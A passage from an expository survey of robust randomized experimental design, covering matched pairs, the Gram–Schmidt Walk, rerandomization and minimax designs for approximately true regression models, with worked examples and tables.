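so it depends entirely on how alike the two members of each pair are.

Bai (2022), in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials*, starts by assuming that the experimenter knows how the units rank by their expected midpoint given the covariates. Pairing neighbours in this ranking then gives the lowest mean squared error of any stratified design that treats a random half of each stratum. To prove this, Bai first shows that every such design is equivalent to choosing a pairing at random and then flipping a coin in each pair to decide which unit is treated. Complete randomization of four units, for instance, is equivalent to choosing among the three possible pairings with equal probability before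 flipping the coins. The best pairing therefore does at least as well as any of these designs. Pairing neighbours is best because it minimizes the sum of squared differences in expected midpoint within pairs.

The theorem compares only stratified designs. If the four units' outcomes lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 has an error of 1/2, while always splitting the units into {0, 3} and {1, 2} has none. But that split relies on the exact shape of the relationship, whereas Bai's pairs rely only on the order of the units. If outcomes rise with a single covariate, such as a pupil's previous test score, both with and without treatment, the experimenter can pair on that covariate.

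Suppose the outcome is yes-or-no and the experimenter knows how the units rank by their chance of success, but not the chances themselves. Kapelner, Krieger and Azriel (2022), in *The Role of Pairwise Matching in Experimental Design for an Incidence Outcome*, prove that pairing neighbours in this ranking is minimax among all designs with groups of equal size and an equal chance of treatment for every unit.

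The reason is easiest to see if we ignore chance variation in individual outcomes. The gaps between neighbours in the ranking add up to at most 1, so the squared gaps within pairs also add up to at most 1, and the error is at most 4/n². No design with equal groups can guarantee a smaller error, because if only the top-ranked unit succeeds, its group's success rate is 2/n higher than the other group's, whichever group it is in. For 100 units, the bound is 0.0004, while complete randomization has an error of about 0.01 if the top half of the units succeed.

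Hull studies pairs about which the experimenter knows nothing useful. Suppose four units, now numbered 1 to 4, form the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) and have the outcomes (1, 0, 1, 0) whether or not they are treated, so the true effect is zero.

| Treated units | Probability | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/4 | −1 | 1 |

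The mean squared error is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for complete randomization and 1/4 for coin flips with the centred estimator. Hull proves that, for outcomes between L and U, pairs always have a worst case of 2(U − L)²/n, twice that of the coin flips. No linear estimator that rises one for one with the treatment effect can improve on this. In the worst case, using pairs is like losing half of the units, whatever the sample size.

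Both results can be right because the adversary in Hull's theorem can put opposite outcomes into every pair, while Bai's experimenter knows enough to rule this out. Kapelner and colleagues show that pairing units at random gives the same error as complete randomization, so useless covariates alone don't make pairing worse. Pairing does worse than complete randomization only if the average squared difference in outcomes within the chosen pairs is larger than the average over all possible pairs of units. In the table's example, these averages are 1 and 2/3.

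For outcomes between 0 and 1, pairs have a lower error than the worst-case error of coin flips, 1/n, if the average squared difference within pairs is below 1/2. For yes-or-no outcomes that treatment does not affect, this condition holds when fewer than half of the pairs contain one success and one failure. Most experimenters who match on a sensible covariate can probably expect this. Hull says the worst case is likely too pessimistic when the pairs are based on real information.

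Bai's simulations support pairing in ordinary trials. They use data from ten experiments in a leading economics journal, most of which had already assigned treatment within strata. Pairing on the outcome's pre-experiment value would have reduced the mean squared error by 24 percent on average, and by 56 percent in the best case. With several covariates, the ranking is usually unknown, so the experimenter has to approximate it. For a school trial, Bai suggests predicting each pupil's score from an earlier cohort's records and pairing on the prediction. The experimenter could also pair pupils who are similar across all the covariates.

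Kallus derives this second kind of matching from a minimax argument. Suppose two units' expected outcomes can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their covariates. If the adversary chooses the relationship between covariates and outcomes after seeing the assignment, as in Kasy's analysis, the best assignments pair units to minimize the total distance within pairs and give the two units in each pair different treatments. These assignments are all equally good, so a coin flip in each pair can choose among them.

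### Too many covariates to match

Matching on distance requires each unit to have a close neighbour. With n units and d covariates, the distance to the nearest neighbour typically shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many units. That is four times as many for two covariates and about a thousand times as many for ten.

In *The Limits of Experimental Design*, Cytrynbaum (2026) measures how this affects precision by comparing n times the variance of the estimate, where n is the number of units, with a lower bound. A design would reach the bound if it perfectly balanced the predictable part of the outcomes. Otherwise, it exceeds the bound by 4n times the average squared imbalance it leaves. For matched pairs with d covariates, the worst-case excess is at least about 0.06 × n^(−2/d) under any pairing rule, even if the experimenter knows that outcomes are linear in the covariates.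 For 1,000 units, n^(−2/d) is 0.001 with two covariates, 0.06 with five, 0.25 with ten and 0.50 with twenty.

Practice can be far from the theory. In a recent American trial of a basic income, researchers matched 3,000 participants in groups of three on several dozen covariates. With that many participants, n^(−2/d) would be 0.64 for pairs matched on 36 covariates, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10¹⁸ participants.

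Every other design has the same problem if the outcomes may depend on the covariates in any smooth way. Cytrynbaum proves that if each unit has an even chance of treatment, the design's worst-case excess is at least a constant times n^(−2s/d), where s measures how smooth the relationship is and d is the number of covariates. The excess can therefore vanish only if d grows more slowly than the logarithm of n, which is about 8 for 3,000 units. In the proof of a closely related bound, the adversary draws the relationship at random from a family of functions that vary from place to place in the covariate space. With many covariates, most units have no near neighbour to offset this local variation, so every assignment, and therefore every lottery over assignments, leaves some imbalance on average.

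If the experimenter can assume only that units with similar covariates have somewhat similar outcomes, no design achieves a faster rate than matched pairs for a fixed number of covariates. But matched pairs can't take advantage of a simpler relationship between covariates and outcomes when there is one.

As an alternative, Cytrynbaum guards against fewer relationships. In an additive model, each covariate may affect the outcome through any smooth curve, but the covariates do not interact. The kernel for this model is an average of kernels that each use one covariate. Cytrynbaum uses it in the Gram–Schmidt Walk, an algorithm that balances covariates while keeping the assignment random. The number of covariates can then grow almost as fast as n, or almost as fast as √n if the model also includes interactions between pairs of covariates. However, even as n grows, the variance may stay above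 the bound by four times the average squared size of whatever the model misses.

In simulations based on 12 published experiments, with 96 to 1,200 units and 7 to 51 covariates, the additive design had a lower variance than matched pairs in all 12. A design meant to guard against every smooth relationship did about as well as matched pairs on average. Cytrynbaum prefers a combined design, which matches units into pairs and then uses the additive kernel to decide jointly which member of each pair to treat. The pairs give some protection against interactions that the additive model leaves out.

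## Balancing covariates with a limit on the worst-case loss

Cytrynbaum's additive design does well when the covariates predict the outcome. If they predict nothing, balancing them can make the estimate worse than coin flips would. An experimenter can limit this loss in advance by choosing how far the design's worst-case loss may exceed the minimax value, then balancing the covariates as well as that limit allows.

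### Efron's compromise

Balancing the observed covariates improves precision if they predict the outcome, while randomness protects against characteristics that nobody recorded. Every design is a compromise between the two. *Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea back at least to Bradley Efron's 1971 paper. Efron wrote of "accidental bias", which is close to what Harshaw and colleagues mean by a lack of robustness.

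They measure it by the largest eigenvalue of Q, which is the covariance matrix of the assignments. They don't require equal groups, and their estimator divides each group's total by its expected size, n/2. If M is the average of the squared midpoints mᵢ², then

mean squared error = (4M/n) × (w₁²λ₁ + … + wₙ²λₙ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of Q. The squared weights add up to 1 and measure how closely the midpoints line up with each eigenvector, so the error is proportional to a weighted average of the eigenvalues. As before, the adversary puts all the weight on the largest eigenvalue.

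The eigenvalues still add up to n. With four units, they are (1, 1, 1, 1) for coin flips, (0, 4/3, 4/3, 4/3) for complete randomization, (0, 0, 2, 2) for matched pairs, and (0, 0, 0, 4) for a single partition. Coin flips have the smallest maximum eigenvalue, so the minimax error is 4M/n. A zero eigenvalue eliminates the error from outcomes that lie in its direction. For complete randomization, this is the direction in which all outcomes are equal, so it is usually better than coin flips when the outcomes are known to be positive.

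If the eigenvalues of Q could be zero in the d covariate directions and equal in all the others, with the same total, the largest would be only n/(n − d), or 1.05 for 296 units and 13 covariates. But each unit must go entirely into one group, and there may be no probability distribution over such assignments that gives this Q. Even if one exists, sampling from it may take too much computation.

### A random walk to the final assignment

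The Gram–Schmidt Walk design avoids this problem by building the assignment in small random steps. Harshaw and colleagues adapted it from a 2019 algorithm by Bansal, Dadush, Garg and Lovett for splitting vectors into two groups with similar sums.

The experimenter first picks a number φ between 0 and 1, then divides each unit's covariates by ξ, the length of the longest covariate vector in the sample, and multiplies them by √(1 − φ). Each unit also gets its own artificial covariate, which equals √φ for that unit and 0 for all the others. Together, these are the unit's augmented covariates. No assignment can balance a characteristic that only one unit has, so the artificial covariates make the assignments more like independent coin flips.

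1. Every unit starts with a fractional assignment of 0, halfway between treatment (+1) and control (−1).
2. The algorithm picks an undecided unit at random as the pivot.
3. It chooses a direction in which to move the fractional assignments. The pivot's coordinate is 1 and decided units stay where they are. The other coordinates are whatever keeps the augmented covariates closest to balance.
4. It calculates how far it can go forwards and backwards in this direction before some unit reaches +1 or −1.
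5. It takes one of these two moves at random. The shorter move is more likely, in exactly the proportion that makes the average movement zero.
6. Any unit at +1 or −1 is now decided. The pivot keeps its role until it is decided, and the algorithm repeats from step 2 or 3 until no undecided units remain.

Each round settles the assignment of at least one unit, so there are at most n rounds. Because the average movement is zero, every unit keeps an even chance of treatment and the estimator is unbiased.

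The four units with covariates 0, 1, 2 and 3 have centered covariates −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If φ is 1/2 and unit 3 is the first pivot, the best direction moves unit 3 by 1, unit 0 by 0.45, unit 1 by 0.15 and unit 2 by −0.15. Unit 0 moves the same way as unit 3 because their centered covariates cancel. A fair coin decides whether unit 3 gets the treatment. If it does, unit 0 moves to 0.45. Later rounds don't change this value on average, so unit 0 also gets the treatment with probability (1 + 0.45)/2, or about 73 percent, compared with 50 percent under independent coin flips.

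| φ | Chance that units 0 and 3 share a group when unit 3 is the first pivot | Upper bound on the error if outcomes follow the covariate with a slope of 1 | Cap on the worst-case error, relative to coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 60% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 73% | 0.78 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 82% | 0.65 | 4 |

The third column assumes that outcomes are also measured from their mean. The cap has no effect in the last row, because even a single partition of four units has a worst-case loss only four times that of coin flips.

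The cap comes from an inequality that Harshaw and colleagues prove for the whole walk. Whatever weights one puts on the augmented covariates, the variance of the weighted difference between the groups' totals is at most the sum of the squared weights. Suppose all the weight is on the artificial covariates. The difference is then √φ times a weighted sum of the assignments, so φ times the variance of that sum is at most the sum of the squared weights. No eigenvalue of Q can therefore exceed 1/φ, and

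worst-case mean squared error ≤ (1/φ) × 4M/n

With φ = 4/5, the error is at most 25 percent above the minimax value, however misleading the covariates are. Putting all the weight on the real covariates instead gives a limit on imbalance. For any linear function of the covariates whose squared coefficients add up to 1, the squared difference between the groups' totals averages at most ξ²/(1 − φ). Under coin flips, this average typically grows in proportion to the number of units, n. The walk's average is therefore roughly the coin-flip average multiplied by the number of covariates and divided by n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

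The trade-off cannot be improved much without further assumptions. Harshaw and colleagues construct covariates for which any design that matches the guaranteed balance of the walk with φ = 0.9 must have a largest eigenvalue of at least 1.08. The walk guarantees a largest eigenvalue of at most 1.11.

### A regression that nobody runs

Most experimenters expect their covariates to be somewhere between perfect and useless. For these cases, the mean squared error is at most 4L/n, where

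L = min over β of [ |m − Xβ|²/(φn) + ξ²|β|²/((1 − φ)n) ]

In this formula, m is the list of midpoints, X the table of covariates, β a list of coefficients, and |·|² a sum of squares. L is the smallest loss in a ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. The first term is the part of the outcomes that a linear function of the covariates misses, multiplied by 1/φ. The second is the penalty on the function's coefficients. The experimenter only compares the two groups' raw outcomes, and the way the walk assigned the units keeps the error within the bound. The regression itself can't be run, because m is never observed. If the covariates don't help predict the outcomes, the best β is zero and the bound is again 1/φ times the minimax error.

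With a fixed set of covariates that aren't nearly redundant, the penalty becomes negligible as n grows. The error is then at most 1/φ times what it would be if the experimenter could perfectly balance the predictable part of the outcomes without any penalty. So, as a rule of thumb, φ should be at least 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the covariates explain. If R² is 0.1, a φ of 0.9 or more keeps the error in large samples no worse than with coin flips. The experimenter has to guess R² before the trial, which is easier with a baseline measurement of the outcome.

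Very low values of φ are seldom worth using. Lowering φ from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the bound by about 10 percent if the covariates predict the outcomes perfectly, but makes it ten times worse if they predict nothing. Harshaw and colleagues suggest a value close to 1 in large samples, though at exactly 1 the design ignores the covariates.

### A comparison on Egyptian businesses

Harshaw and colleagues compared designs on data from 296 small businesses in an Egyptian trial of insurance against economic shocks. They balanced 13 covariates, assumed no treatment effect, and drew a million assignments from each design. They used two outcomes from the trial and made up two more. The covariates predict one of the made-up outcomes perfectly. The other is an adverse outcome that combines the worst directions of five designs that heavily emphasize balance. The last four columns give the root mean squared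 error relative to assigning treatments by coin flips.

| Design | Largest eigenvalue | Hired a worker (R² = 0.07) | Profits (R² = 0.42) | Adverse outcome (R² near 0) | Perfectly predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complete randomization | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matched pairs | 2.05 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.37 |
| Walk, φ = 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
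| Walk, φ = 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| Walk, φ = 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Walk, φ = 0.1, equal groups | 1.50 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Single partition | 296 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 2.72 | 0.26 |

The eigenvalues are simulation estimates and run slightly high. For the first three designs, the exact values are 1, 1.003 and 2.

The guarantee was very cautious. A φ of 0.1 allows an eigenvalue of 10, but the actual eigenvalue was 1.5, and the adverse outcome raised the root mean squared error by only 22 percent. The single partition did extremely well on profits but badly on the adverse outcome. Its worst possible outcome would have multiplied the root mean squared error by 17.

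The profits column overstates the benefit of balancing. Complete randomization, which ignores the covariates, already lowers the figure to 0.71, because average profits are well above zero and this estimator is less accurate when group sizes vary. The walk with equal groups reduces the error by about another fifth. Harshaw and colleagues don't prove results for this equal-groups version, though in the simulations it behaved much like the original. They also warn that the walk balances only linear functions of the covariates, so an experimenter who expects a curve or an interaction has to add it as a covariate.

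### Drawing again when the groups look uneven

Many experimenters who want balance simply redraw the assignment when the groups look too different. Kallus describes researchers clicking "Recalculate" in Excel until they were satisfied. In 2012, Kari Lock Morgan and Donald Rubin turned this habit into a defined procedure called rerandomization. The experimenter first sets a limit on the Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared gap between the groups' covariate means, adjusted for the covariates' variances and correlations. The experimenter then draws complete randomizations until one is within the limit, so all acceptable assignments are equally likely.

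A limit that accepts one assignment in ten takes ten draws on average. With many covariates, the number of draws needed rises quickly as the limit gets stricter. For the Egyptian businesses, 6.8 percent of draws had at most half the imbalance that coin flips produce on average. Only 0.001 percent had at most a tenth of it, so a limit at that level takes about 100,000 draws for each accepted assignment. The strictest rule had a largest eigenvalue of 1.54 and errors close to those of the walk with φ = 0.1.

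Banerjee and colleagues study how much protection redrawing gives up in their model of an experimenter with a sceptical audience, where the payoff is the success rate of the policy chosen after the trial. The experimenter draws K assignments and keeps the one that scores best on some measure of balance. If N is the number of participants and π the share treated, the expected payoff under any prior falls short of the first-best by at most

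√(ln K / (min(π, 1 − π) N))

For 100 people, half of them treated, and 100 draws, this bound is √(4.61/50), or 0.30. A guarantee of being within 30 percentage points of the best success rate is of little use. The working paper's bound for a single draw is about 8 points. With 10,000 people and 100 draws, the 30-point bound falls to 3 points.

The formula is more useful for showing that the bound grows slowly with K. Squaring the number of draws, from 100 to 10,000, multiplies the bound by only 1.4. Banerjee and colleagues therefore suggest keeping K at or below N, which still lets the bound shrink toward zero as the sample grows. They also note that few experimenters need more than 100 draws, since the best of 100 has more than a 99 percent chance of being among the best-balanced 5 percent of all assignments.

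Once K reaches 2^N, the loss stays above a fixed amount however large the sample is. That many draws will usually include the best-balanced assignment, which makes the design almost deterministic. For 100 people, 2^N is about 10³⁰, so nobody will make that many draws by hand. But software that searches directly for the best-balanced assignment produces the same kind of design in one step.

If a researcher keeps drawing until an assignment passes, K is not fixed. Banerjee and colleagues give a bound for this case that depends on the acceptance rate. With 296 people in equal groups, the bound is about 16 points if one draw in ten passes and about 30 points if one in 100,000 passes.

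Kallus has a different objection, that rerandomization usually isn't minimax even when the experimenter is right about the form of the relationship. It gives every acceptable assignment equal probability, whereas the minimax lottery may need unequal probabilities. A variant of the example in which units 0 and 3 smoke shows this. The outcome is again *a* times the covariate, plus *b* for smokers, but smoking can now matter twice as much, so the limit is *a*² + *b*²/4 ≤ 1. Always using {0, 3} against {1, 2} has a worst-case error of 4, and always using {0, 2} against {1, 3} has one of 1. The minimax lottery uses the first partition with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5, for a worst case of 0.8. If the distance gives smoking the same extra weight, no limit achieves 0.8, because a strict limit accepts only {0, 2} against {1, 3}, with a worst case of 1, and a loose limit accepts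 all three partitions with equal probability, with a worst case of 5/3.

The objection doesn't apply when there is only one covariate, because the best single partition is then minimax and a strict enough limit will select it. With several covariates, the loss may well be modest, as it is here. Rerandomization is easy to explain to a research partner, and for many experimenters that probably matters more than the loss.

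### Enough randomness for a test

So far, precision has been the only reason to limit balancing. Fisher also wanted a valid test, which requires some randomness in the assignment whether or not it improves precision.

A randomization test starts from the hypothesis that treatment has no effect on anyone, so the outcomes would have been the same under any assignment. The two-sided p-value is the probability, under this hypothesis, of drawing an assignment whose absolute difference in means is at least as large as the observed one. A single partition allows only two assignments, which swap the treated and control groups and therefore have the same absolute difference. The p-value is then always 1, however large the treatment effect.

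Kallus's remedy is to cap the probability of every assignment and find the minimax lottery under that cap. For a test at level α, the cap is α/2, so that an assignment and its mirror image together have probability at most α. At the 5 percent level, the lottery must therefore include at least 40 assignments, or 20 partitions. Complete randomization of six units has 20 equally likely assignments and can't produce a p-value below 0.10. With eight units there are 70 assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

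The cap makes a rejection possible but not necessarily likely. If the experimenter considers only the 20 best-balanced partitions, the cap forces them to be equally likely. Kallus had tried this version earlier and found that it detected effects less often than a bootstrap test, which resamples the data. Satisfying the cap also does little for robustness. A lottery over 20 partitions has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to n, so the largest must be at least n/20. For 296 units that is about 15, compared with 1.5 for the walk with φ = 0.1.

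Yes-or-no outcomes show how balance and inference interact. Azriel, Krieger and Kapelner (2026), in *Optimal Designs with Robust Inference for Binary Treatment Effects*, treat each person's chance of success as fixed by the covariates and the treatment, and the result itself as random. Smaller blocks contain more similar people, which lowers the variance of the difference in means. But the experimenter also has to estimate this variance, and no unbiased estimate exists. The authors use one based on the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard test for data in blocks. With blocks of size b, it is too high on average by roughly

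b/(b − 1) × (sum of squared individual effects)/n²

where an individual effect is the change in one person's chance of success. The factor b/(b − 1) is also the design's largest eigenvalue. It is 2 for matched pairs and 1.07 for blocks of 16.

Because of these two influences, performance peaks at a block size between pairs and complete randomization. In simulations with 64 people and one covariate that strongly predicts success, a 5 percent test had the following power, or chance of detecting the effect.

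| Number of blocks | Block size | Power with the block-based variance estimate | Power with the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 32 | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 12.3% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 2 | 11.3% | 6.6% |

The hump in the third column is small. A separate run with matched pairs gave 10.6 percent instead of 11.3, so some of the variation is simulation noise. The last column matters more in practice. An experimenter who balances the groups but analyses the trial with the usual formula has less power than with no blocks at all, because that formula does not account for the blocks and overstates the remaining uncertainty. Rerandomization had a power of 12.8 percent with the new estimate and 6.9 percent with the usual one.

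### More than two treatments

The walk assigns units to two groups, but many trials have more. Guo, Liang and Toulis (2025), in *Gaussianized Design Optimization for Covariate Balance in Randomized Experiments*, draw a normal random number for each unit and use its value to assign the treatment. With three treatments, a unit gets the first if its number falls in the lowest third of the normal distribution, the second if it falls in the middle third, and the third if it falls in the highest third. The experimenter controls the design through the correlations between these numbers. An explicit formula relates the correlations to covariate imbalance, and an algorithm adjusts the correlations step by step to reduce the imbalance.

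The problem has many local optima, and the algorithm is only guaranteed to find one near its starting point. If it starts from independent assignments, each step gives up some robustness for balance, so the number of steps acts much like φ. In a simple three-treatment simulation, the mean squared error fell by more than 60 percent with a suitable starting design and measure of imbalance. Guo and colleagues chose outcomes that depend on the covariates in this simulation, so the reduction indicates how much balancing can help when it works.

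The finite selection model has done well on real covariates. Carl Morris developed it in the 1970s for the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned 2,750 American families to as many as 13 insurance plans. The treatment groups take turns choosing units, like captains picking teams, and the order of the turns is random. *Balanced and Robust Randomized Treatment Assignments* (Chattopadhyay, Morris and Zubizarreta, 2025) adds a new rule for the choices. With one covariate, a group first takes the unit furthest from the overall mean, and after that the one furthest from the group's own current mean.

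One example has 12 people aged 24 to 60, with a mean age of 43. The first group takes the 24-year-old and the second takes the 60-year-old. The second group also gets the next turn and takes the 30-year-old, the remaining person furthest in age from 60. When everyone has been chosen, the groups' mean ages are 42.8 and 43.2. For two equal groups, a coin flip decides which group goes first in each pair of turns, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible orders for 12 people. That is enough for a 5 percent randomization test, provided few of the orders lead to the same assignment.

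Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the model on ten randomized studies from the health and social sciences. On average, covariate balance was 68 percent better than with complete randomization and 56 percent better than with rerandomization. The gains in precision could be much smaller, because better balance reduces the estimate's error only to the extent that the covariates predict the outcome. The experimenter conveniently doesn't have to choose a setting for balance, but therefore has no φ with which to limit the loss in advance. For a two-group design of this kind, the experimenter can follow Harshaw and colleagues' advice to draw many trial assignments on a computer, estimate the largest eigenvalue from them, and choose another design if it is too high.

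## Designs for regression models that are only approximately true

In the designs so far, each unit either gets a treatment or does not. In many experiments the treatment is a quantity, such as a drug dose or an oven temperature, and the experimenter also has to decide which values to try. The experimenter then usually fits a simple formula, often a straight line, to the results. The values that are best for estimating the line can be a poor choice if the true relationship is slightly curved.

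### A straight line and a slight curve

Suppose an experimenter can set a dose x anywhere on a scale from −1 to 1, makes n observations with noise variance σ², and fits a straight line by least squares. If the response really is a straight line, the best plan is to make half of the observations at −1 and half at 1, because distant points determine the slope most precisely. George Box and Norman Draper asked in 1959 what happens if it is not. Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, illustrates their answer with a true mean response of a + bx + cx². Let q be the average of x² over the observations. If the design is symmetric around zero, the squared error of the predictions, averaged over all doses, is

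(σ²/n)(1 + 1/(3q)) + c²[(q − 1/3)² + 4/45]

The first term is variance, which is smallest when q is 1. This requires every observation to be at one of the two ends. The second term is squared bias, which is smallest when q is 1/3, the value for observations spread evenly over the interval. The number c is the gap at x = 0 between the curve and the straight line joining its two ends. The table gives the average squared error for 20 observations with σ = 1.

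| c | Ten observations at each end | Six at each end and eight in the middle | Twenty equally spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.238 | 0.185 |

Observing only the ends is best if there is no curvature, but it is no longer better than equal spacing once c reaches about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. This threshold falls with more observations, because they reduce the variance but not the bias. An experimenter who observes only the ends also can't detect curvature, because the fitted line passes exactly through the average result at each end, however much the response bends in between.

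Box and Draper concluded that when variance and bias both matter, the best design is usually close to the one that minimizes bias alone. The example is consistent with this. If c is 1, the best q is about 0.39, where variance and bias contribute equally. The equally spaced design has a q of 0.37, and its error is within 1 percent of the minimum.

Observations in the middle also make it possible to fit a curve instead of a line. With six observations at each end and eight in the middle, a fitted quadratic has an average squared error of 0.111 whatever c is. This is lower than the line's error for c = 0.5 but higher for c = 0.25, so a slightly wrong formula can still predict better than a more flexible one. The quadratic may also be wrong. Waite and Woods consider Box and Draper's setting somewhat unrealistic because it assumes that the truth is a polynomial of slightly higher degree than the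 fitted one.

### A limit on the departure

In 1975 Peter Huber allowed departures of almost any shape. The mean response is the best-fitting straight line plus an unknown function ψ(x), and the experimenter limits only the overall size of ψ:

∫ψ(x)² dx ≤ κ²/n

Here "best-fitting" means closest to the true response over the whole interval. Without this definition, it would be unclear which part of the response belongs to the line and which to ψ. The adversary chooses ψ, and the worst-case prediction error is

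((σ² + κ²)/n) × [(1 − ν)V + νB], where ν = κ²/(σ² + κ²)

V is the variance of the predictions and B is their largest possible squared bias, each integrated over the doses and measured on its own scale. The mixing weight ν reflects how much the experimenter worries about a wrong formula compared with noise. For a straight line, the best design goes from the classical one at ν = 0, with observations only at the ends of the dose range, to a uniform one at ν = 1.

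For intermediate weights ν, Huber's minimax design for the straight line has a density proportional to x² − α wherever that is positive, and zero elsewhere. If ν is below about 0.24, α is positive and the design places no observations in the middle of the interval. At ν = 0.5, the design covers the whole interval but is about four times as dense at the ends as at the centre. With 20 observations, neighbouring doses are then about 0.2 apart in the middle and 0.05 apart near the ends.

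In the example with σ = 1, a weight of ν = 0.5 allows curvature of up to c = 0.53, or any other departure of the same overall size. The limit κ²/n shrinks as n grows, which keeps bias and variance comparable in the theory, but real curvature does not depend on the sample size. So to guard against the same curve with 200 observations, the experimenter would have to raise ν from 0.5 to about 0.91.

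The minimax design depends on the form of the limit on ψ as well as on its size. Several researchers limited the height of ψ at each dose instead of its overall size, and their minimax designs commonly put all the observations at a few extreme points. Wiens considers such designs clearly not robust because they take no observations in the interior of the dose range. By contrast, he reports that the uniform design maximizes the minimum power of a lack-of-fit test over all departures of at least a given overall size.

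For more complicated formulas, Wiens's rule of thumb is to spread the classical design's repeated observations into clusters of nearby points. The classical design for a cubic, for instance, uses only the doses −1, −0.45, 0.45 and 1. A minimax design for 20 observations that weights bias and variance equally keeps the doses −1 and 1 but replaces each inner dose with five doses between 0.33 and 0.54 from the centre.

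### Spikes and random placement

Huber's design is a density, so no experiment with finitely many doses can implement it exactly. If the dose can vary continuously, any finite list of fixed doses has an unbounded worst case. This is because the limit applies only to the integral of ψ², so ψ can have arbitrarily tall spikes at the chosen doses if the spikes are narrow enough.

Suppose the limit on the integral is 0.05, and the experimenter observes only the two ends. If the adversary puts a spike of height h at x = 1, the results there are too high by h, and the fitted line is wrong by h(1 + x)/2 at every dose x. The average squared error from the spike is h²/3. Within the limit, a spike 0.01 wide can cause an average squared error of about 1.7, and one 0.001 wide can cause about 17. Equally spaced doses don't solve this, because the adversary can put spikes wherever the observations are.

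Waite and Woods solve this problem by shifting all the doses by the same random distance before the experiment. If the shift is uniform over a range of 0.2, a spike 0.01 wide hits the end observations with a probability of only 1/20, and its expected contribution falls to about 0.08. A spike a tenth as wide does ten times the damage but is ten times less likely to hit, so its expected contribution is the same. The worst case is now finite, provided that the adversary chooses the spike before the shift is drawn, as in Wald's version of the game.

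Their larger example has 12 runs, three factors that each range from −1 to 1, and a quadratic formula that is only approximately right. They start from the classical design, pull its points in from the boundary, separate the repeated ones, and then choose the best range for the random shift, 0.27. The shifted design has a worst-case expected error of 7.03σ². The classical design's error is 3.92σ² if the formula is exactly right, but unbounded if it isn't. Allowing for the departure from the formula therefore raises the guaranteed root mean squared error by 34 percent. If the formula is right, the shifted design is typically about 70 percent as efficient as the classical one. A 70-minute computer search for a better strategy lowered the bound only to 6.84σ².

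It is debatable whether experimenters need protection against spikes. In *Jittering and Clustering*, Wiens (2024) repeats his earlier view that an approximate design that is robust against realistic departures is better than an exact solution to an unrealistic problem. He acknowledges that such approximations have become controversial, and he proposes two random methods. Jittering draws each dose from a small interval around a point of the minimax design. Clustering draws doses from densities concentrated near the classical points, so the experimenter need not derive the minimax design. In his examples, jittering does better with one draw in each interval than with completely random draws, and its expected loss is then nearly as small as that of Huber's ideal density.

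The problem also disappears if the equipment allows only a finite number of settings, since a spike can't then be narrower than one setting.

### Choosing the mixing weight

Few experimenters can say how large an unknown departure from the model might be. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, shows that they can set a limit on bias instead. Each minimax design minimizes a weighted sum of variance and worst-case bias, so it has the smallest variance among designs with no more worst-case bias, and the smallest worst-case bias among designs with no more variance. The experimenter can therefore calculate variance and worst-case bias for a range of weights and choose an acceptable pair.

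Wiens's example is a straight-line model with 40 equally spaced settings from −1 to 1. The figures below use his units, in which the smallest possible worst-case squared bias is 1. The middle row comes from applying his formulas to the weight he chose.

| Design | Variance | Worst-case squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two ends (ν = 0) | 54.0 | 20 |
| ν = 0.28 | 55.5 | 6.0 |
| All 40 settings equally (ν = 1) | 80 | 1 |

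The middle design puts nearly all the observations at the four settings closest to each end. This small amount of spreading removes 70 percent of the worst-case squared bias and adds less than 3 percent to the variance. Removing the rest of the avoidable bias increases the variance much more. Wiens chose this weight so that the square root of the worst-case bias figure would be a third of the square root of the variance figure, a ratio he suggests as a guide.

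The theory so far assumes least squares, which a few wild observations can badly distort. M-estimation reduces their influence, for example by treating small residuals as least squares does but limiting the effect of large ones. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, prove that in large samples the worst-case prediction error has the same form for these estimators as for least squares. Only the noise variance in the formula changes, which changes the weight ν. If the errors are normal, ν falls by at most 0.11. In examples with a line and a cubic, even the case with the largest difference gave identical designs after rounding to whole numbers of observations. They conclude that an experimenter can choose the design without knowing which of these estimators the analyst will use. If the loss also gives less weight to large prediction errors, the designs typically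 become more spread out.

Hu and Wiens found that their designs are also minimax over broad classes of correlated errors. This is because they limit the size of the errors' covariance matrix, and independent errors with the largest permitted variance are the worst case within that limit. However, the limit has to be large enough to include the correlation that worries the experimenter, which weakens the result. If 20 errors all have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the permitted variance must be 2.9 times the actual one. The guarantee is then looser, and a weight ν that would have been 0.5 for uncorrelated errors falls to 0.26, so correlation can still affect the choice of design.

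### Treatment effects when units arrive one at a time

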